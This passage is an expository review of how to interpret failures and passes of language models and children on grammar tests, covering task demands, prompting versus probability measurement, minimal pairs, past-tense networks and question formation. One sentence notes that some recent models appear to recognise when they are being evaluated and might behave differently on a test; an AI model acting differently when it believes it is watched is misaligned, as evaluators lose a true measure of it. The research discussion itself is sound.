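When ChatGPT chose the wrong sentence in Katzir's test, he concluded that it lacked a rule every English-speaking child grasps. Psychologists who study children are wary of inferring missing knowledge from a wrong answer, because children often fail tests of things they know.

How much a failure shows depends on how often someone with the knowledge would fail anyway. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a child knows some rule, and that a child who doesn't know it fails our test 95% of the time. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a child who fails is to know the rule, given how often children who know it fail.

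| How often a child who knows the rule fails | Chance that a child who failed knows the rule |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 90% | 49% |

In the bottom row the failure tells us almost nothing, because nearly everyone fails the test.

### Children who know more than they show

Children pass the wug test years after they start using plurals correctly. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ___". Besides knowing the plural rule, a child has to accept a new word at once, work out what the adult wants and answer on demand. Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands.

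Task demands don't explain every mistake on Berko's test. Most of the children could say "glasses", but few gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass", and they did much better with "wug". The task was the same for both invented words, so the difference must have something to do with the words. Perhaps the children had not yet extended the rule to words ending in "s", or perhaps "tass" already sounded plural to them.

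Berko and Roger Brown (1960) described a boy who called his toy fish a "fis". When an adult asked whether it was his "fis", he said no and kept objecting until the adult said "fish". His pronunciation suggested that he did not distinguish the two sounds, but his objections showed that he could hear the difference.

Young children also find it hard to judge sentences, as de Villiers and de Villiers discussed in 1974. A child can put words in the right order every day and still be unable to say whether someone else has.

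In these cases the children's other behaviour shows what they know. Children's mistakes with pronouns are harder to interpret. To an adult, "Mama Bear is washing her" cannot mean that Mama Bear is washing herself, but many children accept this meaning until they are about six. Some researchers think these children lack part of the rule that excludes it. Others think they know the rule but cannot yet compare the possible meanings quickly enough to apply it.

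In 1990 Chien and Wexler reported that children who made this mistake mostly rejected the same meaning in sentences like "Every bear is washing her". This suggests that they know the grammatical rule and that something else goes wrong when the subject is a particular bear. Critics replied that differences between the stories and pictures used with the two kinds of sentence could have produced the contrast. Researchers still disagree about what the children are missing.

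### Fair comparisons

Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should treat the failures of machines as carefully as psychologists treat those of infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tried a test that requires only looking. Infants stared longer at an object that seemed to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall.

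Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers never learn to speak. This might be because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds, so researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim, the chimpanzee whose sign combinations Yang later analysed. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Removing a task demand made one apparent difference disappear but strengthened the evidence for the other.

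Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people with machines, and illustrated each with research on networks that recognise images.

| Rule | Apparent difference | Result of a fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine human limits | Changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog | When networks received images through a model of the human retina, the changes that fooled them made the cat look doglike to people too |
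| Give people the machine's limits | Networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle | People who had to pick from the networks' labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict |
| Fit the task to each | As a patch of a picture shrinks, people suddenly stop recognising the object, while networks get worse gradually | Networks also failed suddenly when researchers used patches chosen to suit networks |

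Some failures remain after researchers check the test for unfair demands. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to recognise relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. Firestone found no unfair demand that could explain the failure. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and limiting the networks' vision would hardly have helped them. He concluded that this difference between people and networks was probably deep, though the result applies only to networks with that design and training.

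The third rule is the most useful for language and also the easiest to abuse. It lets researchers measure where an infant looks and which word a model assigns a higher probability, even though neither test would work on the other learner. But researchers who can choose a different test for each learner can also choose tests that make their preferred learner look better.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

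There are two ways to find out whether a model predicts "are" or "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". One is to give the model those words and read the probabilities of the two verbs. The other is to quote the words in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with direct probability measurements in six models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judge single sentences and choose the better of two sentences. Hu and Levy worded the question for each task in three ways.

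Reading the models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. When asked about grammar, the models did better when given both sentences of a minimal pair than when given only one. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the answers matched the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

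They suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to competence and its answers to questions correspond to performance. Katzir rejects any such distinction, writing in a passage they quote that when models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". Models don't get tired, and they always compute the same probabilities from the same text, but this only rules out the kinds of interference that affect people. Answering a question about a sentence is a different computation from predicting its words, and a network may use information in one that it fails to use in the other.

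Probabilities can also mislead, as they did when GPT-2 preferred "The moon emerge" to "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues, in their work on string probability, explain such cases by treating each sentence as the expression of a message, with a small chance ε of a grammatical slip. If K different slips are possible, their assumptions imply roughly that

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(message) × (1 − ε)

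P(sentence with one slip) ≈ P(message) × ε(1 − ε) / K

When a correct and an incorrect sentence express the same message, the message's probability cancels out, and the correct sentence is K/ε times as probable, where ε is the rate of slips and K is the number of possible slips. With one slip per 100 messages and ten possible slips, it is 1,000 times as probable. When the messages differ, as when one sentence is about one moon and the other about several, the difference in their probabilities can outweigh the effect of grammar. A model that fails on such a pair may still have learned the rule.

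### Eighty sentences, two verdicts

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, covering eight constructions, and asked each model about each sentence ten times.

| Model | Correct answers | "Yes" answers |
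|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59% | 60% |
| text-davinci-003 | 56% | 89% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 75% |

A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50% on the test. None of the models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, while 80 English speakers did far better. Unlike the models, the people also became more accurate and more consistent when the sentences were repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were not sensitive to the errors and were not yet fit to serve as theories of human language.

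A habit of saying yes could hide what a child or a language model knows. According to *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, people tend to say yes whatever the truth is, perhaps because of social pressure or because they imitate the answers they usually hear. The paper reports that 16 openly available models often favoured one answer too.

But this bias doesn't explain the low scores. Dentella and colleagues also calculated d′, which measures how well someone tells two things apart regardless of which answer they favour. It was about 0.63, where zero is chance. Someone with that d′ and no bias would get only about 62% right.

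The changing answers are weaker evidence. The researchers used the models' default settings, under which chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% will then output "no" in about three out of ten trials, although nothing inside it has changed. People can also remember their earlier answers, whereas a model has access to its own only if they are included in the text it receives.

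*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) retested models on the same materials without asking them questions. The researchers wrote a partner for each sentence to make a minimal pair, then compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, the nesting of clauses that makes "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" hard to read. People had scored 47% on such sentences. The differences in probability also predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7.

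The original test had also treated people and models differently. People pressed one of two keys, while the models answered in free text, which the researchers then classified. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people had seen, the preference for "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored close to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people had, but the sentences were already online by then and may have been in the newer models' training data.

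Some of the people's "mistakes" may have been correct for the way they speak. On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, the participants split into one group that followed the answer key and another that accepted every sentence. Dentella and colleagues attributed the mistakes partly to tiredness, distraction and pressing the wrong key, but such lapses would not divide people as neatly as a real difference in how they speak. Likewise, 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key counted as wrong.

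Millière agrees that the original negative results need strong qualification. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

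The formula given earlier explains why. Suppose that one grammatical sentence expresses a rare message and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, while another expresses a common message and has a probability of 10⁻¹². A grammatical error makes the common sentence 1,000 times less probable, but at 10⁻¹⁵ it is still 1,000 times more probable than the rare one. Hu and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap in this way, and confirmed it with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. A model may still contain information that distinguishes individual grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) found such information in the internal states of 25 models.

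So the missing cut-off is not evidence that the models lack grammar. Dentella and colleagues did show that these models could not judge whether a single sentence is correct, which adults do easily. But the minimal-pair results contradict their stronger conclusion that the models were insensitive to the errors.

### Smaller models and harder tests

If task demands hide what a learner knows, they should hide more in weaker learners. Hu and Frank (2024) took this prediction from child psychology in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look at an object when someone names it, long before they can name it themselves. The researchers tested 13 models with one billion to 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of a test for each of four abilities, one with greater task demands.

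| Ability | More demands | Fewer demands | Did the gap shrink as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Choose from a list | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one | Not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about it | Read the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
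| Recognising the grammatical sentence in a pair | Say which is more correct | Compare the probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

For the three abilities with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. If a small model scores 90% on one version and 60% on the other, the gap is 2.20 − 0.41, or 1.79. If a large model scores 98% and 95%, the gap is 3.89 − 2.94, or 0.95. This scale keeps the gap from shrinking just because both scores are close to 100%.

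They also tested one model on the digit patterns and on word prediction at ten points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier when tested with the version that had fewer demands. A researcher who used only the harder version would have dated both abilities too late, just as someone who relied on the wug test might date children's knowledge of the English plural too late.

In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer. Larger models did not do better on these puzzles, because they strongly favoured the tempting answer. The models failed even when they only had to choose between two answers, so having to write a reply cannot explain the failure.

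A large gap on the tests where models chose from a list need not mean hidden knowledge, because a model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right answer by luck but will hardly ever write it by luck. The grammar test avoids this problem, because guessing gives 50% in both versions, but its result is only just significant. In two of the five model families, the gap on this test hardly changed with model size, and models of every size scored close to chance when asked.

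### Can a model report its own grammar?

The davinci models did badly when asked directly, but this no longer seems to be much of a problem for later, larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters on about 1,000 minimal pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave the sentences, while models with 70 billion or more did better when asked.

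This result fits Hu and Frank's prediction, but it counts against Hu and Levy's suggestion that probabilities are a model's competence and its answers are a less reliable display of it. If a model's answers were only a distorted copy of its probabilities, asking it could at best work as well as measuring those probabilities. Large models may draw on something else when they answer, such as the grammar guides in their training text. They may also ignore influences on string probability that have nothing to do with grammar, such as word frequency.

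The two methods also disagreed about which pairs were difficult. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between them, on a scale where zero means that two sets of answers agree only as often as chance predicts and one means that they agree completely. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, for example, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

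The researchers then tested whether models have special access to their own probabilities. If a model does, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a near twin, such as a model of the same design that started its training from different random numbers. Models' answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, so the answers contained real information about language, but they matched a model's own probabilities no better than a near twin's. On the pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

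This test is hard to pass because the more alike two twin models are, the less room there is for either model's answers to describe itself better than they describe its twin. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and found that the models did this better than other models that had learned the same facts about them. Song and colleagues point out that the models differed in other ways, which could explain the advantage. In the original study, the models also failed at some predictions about longer responses and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. For now, a model's account of its own grammar is evidence about what it can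 say about grammar, and researchers need to check that account against the model's behaviour.

### When the excuse can be checked

If researchers can blame every failure on the test, no result could ever show that a child or a model lacks some piece of knowledge. A researcher who blames the test has to name the particular demand that caused the failure and make a prediction that might turn out to be false. Saying only that the model knows the rule but didn't show it gives no such prediction. But if infants fail because they have poor control of their hands, they should succeed when they only have to look.

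Researchers also need a version of the test that removes the demand but that a learner without the knowledge would still fail. Someone who has never learned Mandarin should do badly on any fair test of Mandarin, however simple the instructions. For a language model, the comparison could be a network with the same design trained only on another language. If that network passed an English grammar test, removing the demand would also have removed the need to know English grammar.

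In Lan and colleagues' study of parasitic gaps, verbs such as "annoy" might have hidden what the models knew. If so, the two models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters should have met the easier criterion. They did badly on that too, so the verbs do not explain their failure. Another demand of the test might explain it, but someone would have to test that too.

The dispute over "Mama Bear is washing her" has lasted because researchers cannot agree on whether they have met these conditions. Both sides can name the demand, but they disagree about whether the sentences with "every bear" remove it or are easier for some reason unrelated to the rule.

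A learner may also respond to the fact of being tested. In one of Piaget's experiments, an adult asks a child whether two rows of counters contain the same number, spreads one row out and asks again. Rose and Blank found in 1974 that children made fewer mistakes when they heard the question only once, after the change. A child may reasonably take a repeated question as a sign that the first answer was wrong. Some recent language models also appear to recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that recognised a grammar test might look for errors it would otherwise pass over, or reject correct sentences because it expected a trick. Researchers can give a model fewer clues that it is being tested if they compare the probabilities it assigns to plain sentences instead of asking it questions.

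A task demand that explains a failed test may also matter outside the test. *Competence and performance revised* (2025), a paper on how children come to understand other people's minds, distinguishes limits on performance that only hide what a child knows at the time from those that affect what the child goes on to learn. Its example is children's ability to work out what a speaker means. A child who misjudges why an adult is asking a question may give the wrong answer, and the same difficulty can change what she learns from everyday conversation.

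The same could be true of grammar. If a child can hold only a few words in memory, she may stumble over long sentences in a test and also take in less of the ones she hears at home. A small language model's trouble with questions about grammar probably does not limit its learning in this way, because the model is trained to predict text and learns from a sentence whether or not it could answer a question about it.

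## What a passed test shows

A learner can also pass a test without having the knowledge the test is meant to measure. One long argument about this began in 1986 with a small neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs and, for a while, made mistakes like a child's.

### "Came", "comed" and "came" again

Children learning English often say "came" correctly at first, then begin to say "comed" as well, and eventually stop saying "comed". Psychologists call errors like this overregularisations, because the child adds the regular ending to an irregular verb. A graph of accuracy against age is roughly U-shaped. The traditional explanation was that children first memorise past tenses one at a time, then discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely.

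In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) built a network that contained no such rule. It had 460 input units, each responding to a short pattern of sounds in a verb, and 460 output units for the sounds of the past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit. After each attempt, the learning procedure compared the output with the correct past tense and slightly strengthened or weakened the connections responsible for any errors.

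Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, such as "come" and "go". After ten rounds, they added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. The network did well on the irregular verbs until the new ones were added. For about 20 rounds after that, forms such as "comed" were stronger in its output than the correct ones, and then the correct forms recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that a rule could describe what children say without existing anywhere in their minds.

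Pinker and Prince pointed out in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that the dip began exactly when the researchers changed the training words, raising the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. With a different change in the mixture, the same network could have produced almost any curve, including the reverse of this one.

Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that their training exaggerated the change, but thought children might go through something similar. The most common English verbs are mostly irregular, so a child whose vocabulary suddenly grew would meet many regular verbs at once. Pinker and Prince checked this against recordings of three children, Adam, Eve and Sarah. About half the verbs each child used were regular, both before the errors began and afterwards. Plurals are also a problem for the explanation, because even the most common English nouns are nearly all regular,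 so a child never goes through a stage with mostly irregular plurals. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

The network's other successes were also less impressive on inspection. Children overregularise some classes of irregular verb more than others, and the network's ranking of these classes correlated with the children's at 0.77 during the first five rounds after the new verbs were added. The correlation fell to 0.31 over the next five rounds and 0.14 over the ten after that. The children's data covered three and a half years, so there was no good reason to prefer the five rounds that fitted best.

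Earlier researchers had published some error rates but had not counted errors systematically across many children. Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in language acquisition*, went through 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. The children used correct forms first, as the U-shaped account predicts, but their errors never outnumbered the correct forms, whereas the network's did for a time. The children's errors also did not increase with the share of regular verbs in their own or their parents' speech. In an earlier version of the study, *Overregularization* (1990), the researchers noted that children's vocabulary usually starts growing quickly at about 18 months, more than a year too early to cause the errors.

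Marcus and colleagues proposed that children have a rule and a memory for exceptions, and fall back on the rule when memory fails. Adults do the same with verbs they have never heard in the past tense. (The past tense of the old verb "shend", meaning "to shame", is "shent", but most people would say "shended".)

The low error rate is disputed. *More overregularizations after all* (2000), a reply by the psychologist Michael Maratsos, argues that three of the children, including Adam and Sarah, went through substantial periods of overregularising, which an average over several years of recordings can hide. But this does not vindicate the original network, because its dip depended on a change in the input that children do not seem to experience.

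Later networks removed some of the 1986 network's flaws. Plunkett and Marchman (1991), in *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron*, added a layer of units between input and output and showed that a network could get worse at individual verbs and then recover without any sudden change in the training set. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a design from machine translation that reads a verb and produces its past tense one sound at a time. The 1986 network represented words so crudely that it could not distinguish *algal* ("straight") from *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in Oykangand, an Australian language. Networks of the newer kind can distinguish such words, and they form past tenses almost perfectly.

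Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. They could not tell from their network's internal computations whether it handled regular and irregular verbs by one process or two, so they made no claim about this. The network's resemblance to people is also in doubt. *Are we there yet?* (2019) re-examined it using invented verbs and found that its agreement with human answers varied between training runs and was weaker overall than that of an older rule-based model.

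At least three mechanisms can produce a dip and a recovery: a sudden increase in regular verbs, competition between patterns in a fixed vocabulary, and a rule combined with an unreliable memory. The curve alone could not distinguish them. Marcus and colleagues made progress by testing whether errors rise with the share of regular verbs, which only the first mechanism predicts.

### Two rules for asking a question

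English speakers turn "The boy can sing" into a question by moving "can" to the front. "Can" is an auxiliary, a helping verb like "is", "has" or "did". Someone who had heard only simple sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give "Can the boy sing?"

For "The boy who is smiling can sing", the main-clause rule correctly gives the question "Can the boy who is smiling sing?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Sentences like this are rare in speech to children, yet Crain and Nakayama found in 1987 that children aged three to five hardly ever made the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts. The errors they did make, such as saying the auxiliary twice, were mostly compatible with the main-clause rule. Linguists have often used this example to argue that children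 are born expecting rules to depend on sentence structure rather than word order.

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, tested whether networks with no such built-in expectation would find the right rule. They took 9.6 million words of speech that North American children had heard, excluding the children's own speech, and used 90% of it for training. This is slightly below the range of 10 to 33 million words that an American child hears by the age of three. They trained ten LSTMs, which carry a running memory from word to word, and ten transformers, which can look back directly at earlier words.

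The networks learned well by ordinary standards. They predicted new speech better than a 5-gram model, which looks only at the previous four words. Most copies also scored over 90% on at least some constructions in a set of minimal pairs covering other areas of grammar.

The researchers then gave the networks six versions of each question and recorded which had the highest probability. The six versions for "The dog who has seen a boy did try" were as follows.

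| Moved to the front | Deleted from the sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First auxiliary | First | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First auxiliary | Main-clause | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| First auxiliary | Neither | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| Main-clause auxiliary | First | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| Main-clause auxiliary | Main-clause | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (correct) |
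| Main-clause auxiliary | Neither | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

Both kinds of network most often chose the second version, which differs from the correct question only in its first word. The correct question was the second-rarest choice. Together, the correct question and the last version, a mistake that children make, accounted for only 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random.

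The favourite version does not follow the first-auxiliary rule either, since that rule would also delete the first auxiliary. To test more directly which rule the networks used, Yedetore and colleagues trained them to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real speech to children. On pairs held back from training, the networks almost always chose the right first word. That result alone would suggest that they had learned how to form questions.

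On sentences where the two rules give different first words, the networks' choices fitted the first-auxiliary rule better than the main-clause rule, but neither rule fully describes their behaviour. With some combinations of auxiliaries, they usually began the question with the same word wherever it had appeared in the statement, and with others they usually began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. First training the networks to predict ordinary speech made the LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the main-clause rule, which is the correct one, and the transformers less likely.

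Yedetore and colleagues conclude that capturing the statistics of children's input is not enough to guarantee that a learner acquires the right rule. They lean towards thinking that a learner needs a built-in preference for sentence structure, but accept that a different general learner might do without one. Their training text also left out intonation, meaning and everything a child sees. Earlier networks trained on huge amounts of internet text did well on similar questions, though they also differed from the networks in this study in other ways.

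The researchers are more cautious about interpreting success than failure. They write that a future network that passed their tests might still be using a shortcut that the test sentences do not rule out. For example, moving the last auxiliary would have given the right answer throughout the six-way test.

### What a minimal pair measures

The six-way choice was harder than most tests of a model's grammar, which offer only two sentences. Hu and colleagues explain in their work on string probability that a choice between two sentences is informative only if both have nearly the same message.

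Two pairs based on one of their examples show why. Suppose again that a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. The message probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | Probability of the message | Effect of the form | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the store himself. | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| He went to the store herself. (ungrammatical) | 10⁻⁹ | 1/1,000 | 10⁻¹² |
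| Cordelia went to the store herself. | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Cordelia went to the store himself. (ungrammatical) | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1/1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Within each pair, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the other. But the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" is 100 times as probable as the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself". A researcher who paired those two sentences would wrongly fail a model that had fully learned the rule.

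Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis and tested them on English and Chinese sentences, using two models for each language. The first was that the more probable the grammatical sentence in a pair is, the more probable the ungrammatical one should be, since they share a message. The researchers found a strong correlation, which was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were less alike. This result supports their theory only modestly, because the sentences in a pair also share most of their words. A program with no grammar that multiplied the frequencies of individual words would probably show a correlation too.

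The second, more demanding prediction is that if a pair is well matched, the gap between its two probabilities and the gap between people's ratings of the two sentences should both reflect how bad the error is. The two gaps were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation weakened when the meanings were less well matched, as predicted, but there was no clear pattern in Chinese.

The third prediction was that the probabilities of unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap, as described earlier. The researchers tried raw probability and four scores adjusted for things like sentence length and word frequency. Even the best score would rank a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time. When the sentences came from the same pair, the models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time. These two figures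 are roughly comparable, so matching the sentences seems to add less than the table above might suggest, at least over the best adjusted score.

The analysis explains why a model that has learned a rule should pass the test. It does not show that a model that passes has learned the rule, because anything else that lowers the probability of the ungrammatical sentence would also help the model pass.

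### Objections to minimal pairs

Programs generated the sentences in BLiMP by filling templates with words, and many of the sentences are odd. Vázquez Martínez and Yang object that this makes the scores hard to relate to human behaviour. People's judgements of a sentence depend on both its grammar and its meaning, and the two interact.

Hu and colleagues can reply that an odd message is equally odd in both sentences of a pair, so the oddness cancels out. Their first test included a set of deliberately implausible sentences. But the reply works only if the chance of a slip hardly depends on the message, and Vázquez Martínez and Yang deny something close to this. The reply also does not apply to every pair in BLiMP. One pair contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture". The second sentence is strange because pictures cannot respect anyone,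 so a model could reject it using facts about pictures.

A related objection is that models should match people's judgements, not just an answer key. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues compared models with human ratings of sentences that linguists had written to test theories of grammar, and found that the two did not agree. Hu and colleagues respond that such studies risk underestimating models if the sentences are not closely matched. Some published pairs are matched very loosely, such as one that pairs a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". When Hu and colleagues removed the pairs whose wording differed most, they found the correlation with human ratings described above. That correlation is evidence that models and people share a tendency,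 but they could still disagree about many individual sentences.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella object even to well-matched pairs, because people don't need a second sentence for comparison. Bazin and colleagues take this argument to mean that people have to meet a much higher standard than models. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Models learn to estimate the probability of text, so probability is the natural thing to measure, and comparing two sentences is meant to cancel the effect of the message on that probability.

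Whether this answer is good enough depends on the conclusion being drawn. Comparing pairs of sentences is a fair way to test whether a model is sensitive to an error. It cannot show that a model judges sentences as people do, because the researcher supplies a correct version for comparison and people can judge a sentence without one. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge the puzzle that today's models almost always write grammatical sentences even though the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap heavily.

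The most recent objection is about where in the sentence the probabilities change. In "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", the last word decides which sentence is grammatical. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if a model prefers the first sentence because of its grammar, the difference in probability should fall mainly on that word. They gave four models, with roughly three to seven billion parameters, prompts that quoted both sentences of a pair and labelled which was grammatical and which was not. They then swapped the sentences, so that the labels were wrong, and measured how much the probability of each word changed.

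As a check, Prins and colleagues used lists of nonsense words that differed in a single real word, and most of the change fell on that word. In two sets of pairs from BLiMP, however, the decisive words accounted for at most half of the change, although they mattered more than other words. High scores did not go with a large share of the change falling on the decisive words. Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on cues other than the linguistic ones, and that benchmark scores overstate the models' grasp of language.

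Nobody appears to have published a reply, but one possible reply follows from how the probabilities are calculated. BLiMP is normally scored without a prompt. When a model that reads from left to right scores the two sentences about Katherine on their own, every word before "herself" or "himself" has the same probability in both. Only the probabilities of the pronoun and the full stop can differ. Any difference in the probabilities of the other words must therefore come from the prompt, where each sentence appears next to a near copy of itself.

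Some of the change at the full stop is also reasonable. "Amanda was respected by some picture" is not yet wrong at "picture", because the next word could be "editors". Even a reader with perfect English would be surprised when the sentence ended there. If all the change did fall on the decisive word, this would still show only where the model responded to the error. A model that had only learned that "Katherine" and "herself" often occur together would respond at the same place as one that had learned the rule.

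### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

A pass is most informative when a learner without the knowledge being tested would probably have failed. Adding more questions of the same kind does little to ensure this, because a learner that moves the first auxiliary will get every simple question right.

The oldest way to rule out repetition is to test with invented words. A child who says that a man who likes to "rick" also "ricked" yesterday cannot be repeating a form she has heard. But a learner can also handle a new word by comparing it with similar words it already knows, so the choice of invented words matters. People add "-ed" to a strange-sounding verb like "ploamph" about as readily as to an ordinary-sounding one like "plip", but the 1986 network's answers depended strongly on how closely the new verb resembled familiar ones. A test that used only verbs like "plip" might have missed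 this difference between people and the network.

Researchers can also look for sentences on which rival rules disagree. One such sentence is rarely enough, as the last-auxiliary rule shows.

| Statement | First auxiliary | Last auxiliary | Main-clause auxiliary (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy can sing. | can | can | can |
| The boy who is smiling can sing. | is | can | can |
| The boy can see the girl who is smiling. | can | is | can |

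Only the main-clause rule gets all three right. A learner might still pass by favouring "can" in every sentence, so the auxiliaries also need to change places. Yedetore and colleagues swapped "can" and "do" in statements such as "The children who can play do learn", and so discovered that the networks' choices depended on particular words.

Simple programs can reveal shortcuts to passing a test that nobody thought of. In 2005 Reali and Christiansen found that a program that used only how often pairs of neighbouring words occur in speech to children usually scored questions like "Is the boy who is smiling singing?" higher than "Is the boy who smiling is singing?" This looked like evidence that children could learn the rule for forming such questions from word-pair statistics. Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that the program succeeded largely because "who is" is a common pair, mostly from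 questions like "Who is that?", which contain no relative clause. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues also found that simple programs could match small language models on tests that use templates. If a program that plainly lacks a rule passes a test of it, a language model's pass on the same test is little evidence that the model has the rule.

Finally, researchers need to know what the learner has already seen. Yedetore and colleagues removed their test questions from both sets of training text so that the networks could not have memorised the answers, but this left near copies in place. A network that has never seen "Can you spell your name?" may have seen "Can you write your name?" and need to change only one word. The statements with two auxiliaries were a better test partly because there were so few similar sentences to copy. If a commercial model's training text is secret, researchers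 can test it on sentences written after its training ended, but if they publish those sentences, they will need new ones for the next model.

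## What looking inside language models adds

Even a careful test may leave a shortcut that nobody thought to rule out, but with a language model, researchers can also look inside. Much recent work of this kind on grammar concerns filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "who" and the empty position in the sentence where it is understood. Linguists have long argued that many different-looking English sentences contain the same kind of link, but researchers cannot tell from a model's right answers whether it processes those sentences in the same way.

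### Three methods on one pair of sentences

Take two unfinished sentences:

- "I know who the man liked"
- "I know that the man liked"

A full stop can follow "liked" in the version with "who", but the version with "that" still needs an object such as "him". To predict this, a model has to carry information from "who" or "that" to "liked", three words later.

Probing is the oldest way to look for that information. A researcher runs the model on many sentences of both kinds, records the activations at "liked", and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those activations alone whether the sentence contained "who" or "that". If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it. A probe could probably also tell whether the sentence began with "I" or "We", which makes no difference to what can follow "liked".

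He and colleagues used activation patching to count the attention heads that carried a name in the ten copies of Pythia. Here, the researcher takes the output of one component, such as an attention head, at "liked" in the "who" sentence and swaps it into the "that" sentence. If a full stop then becomes much more likely, the component carries information about the filler that affects the prediction.

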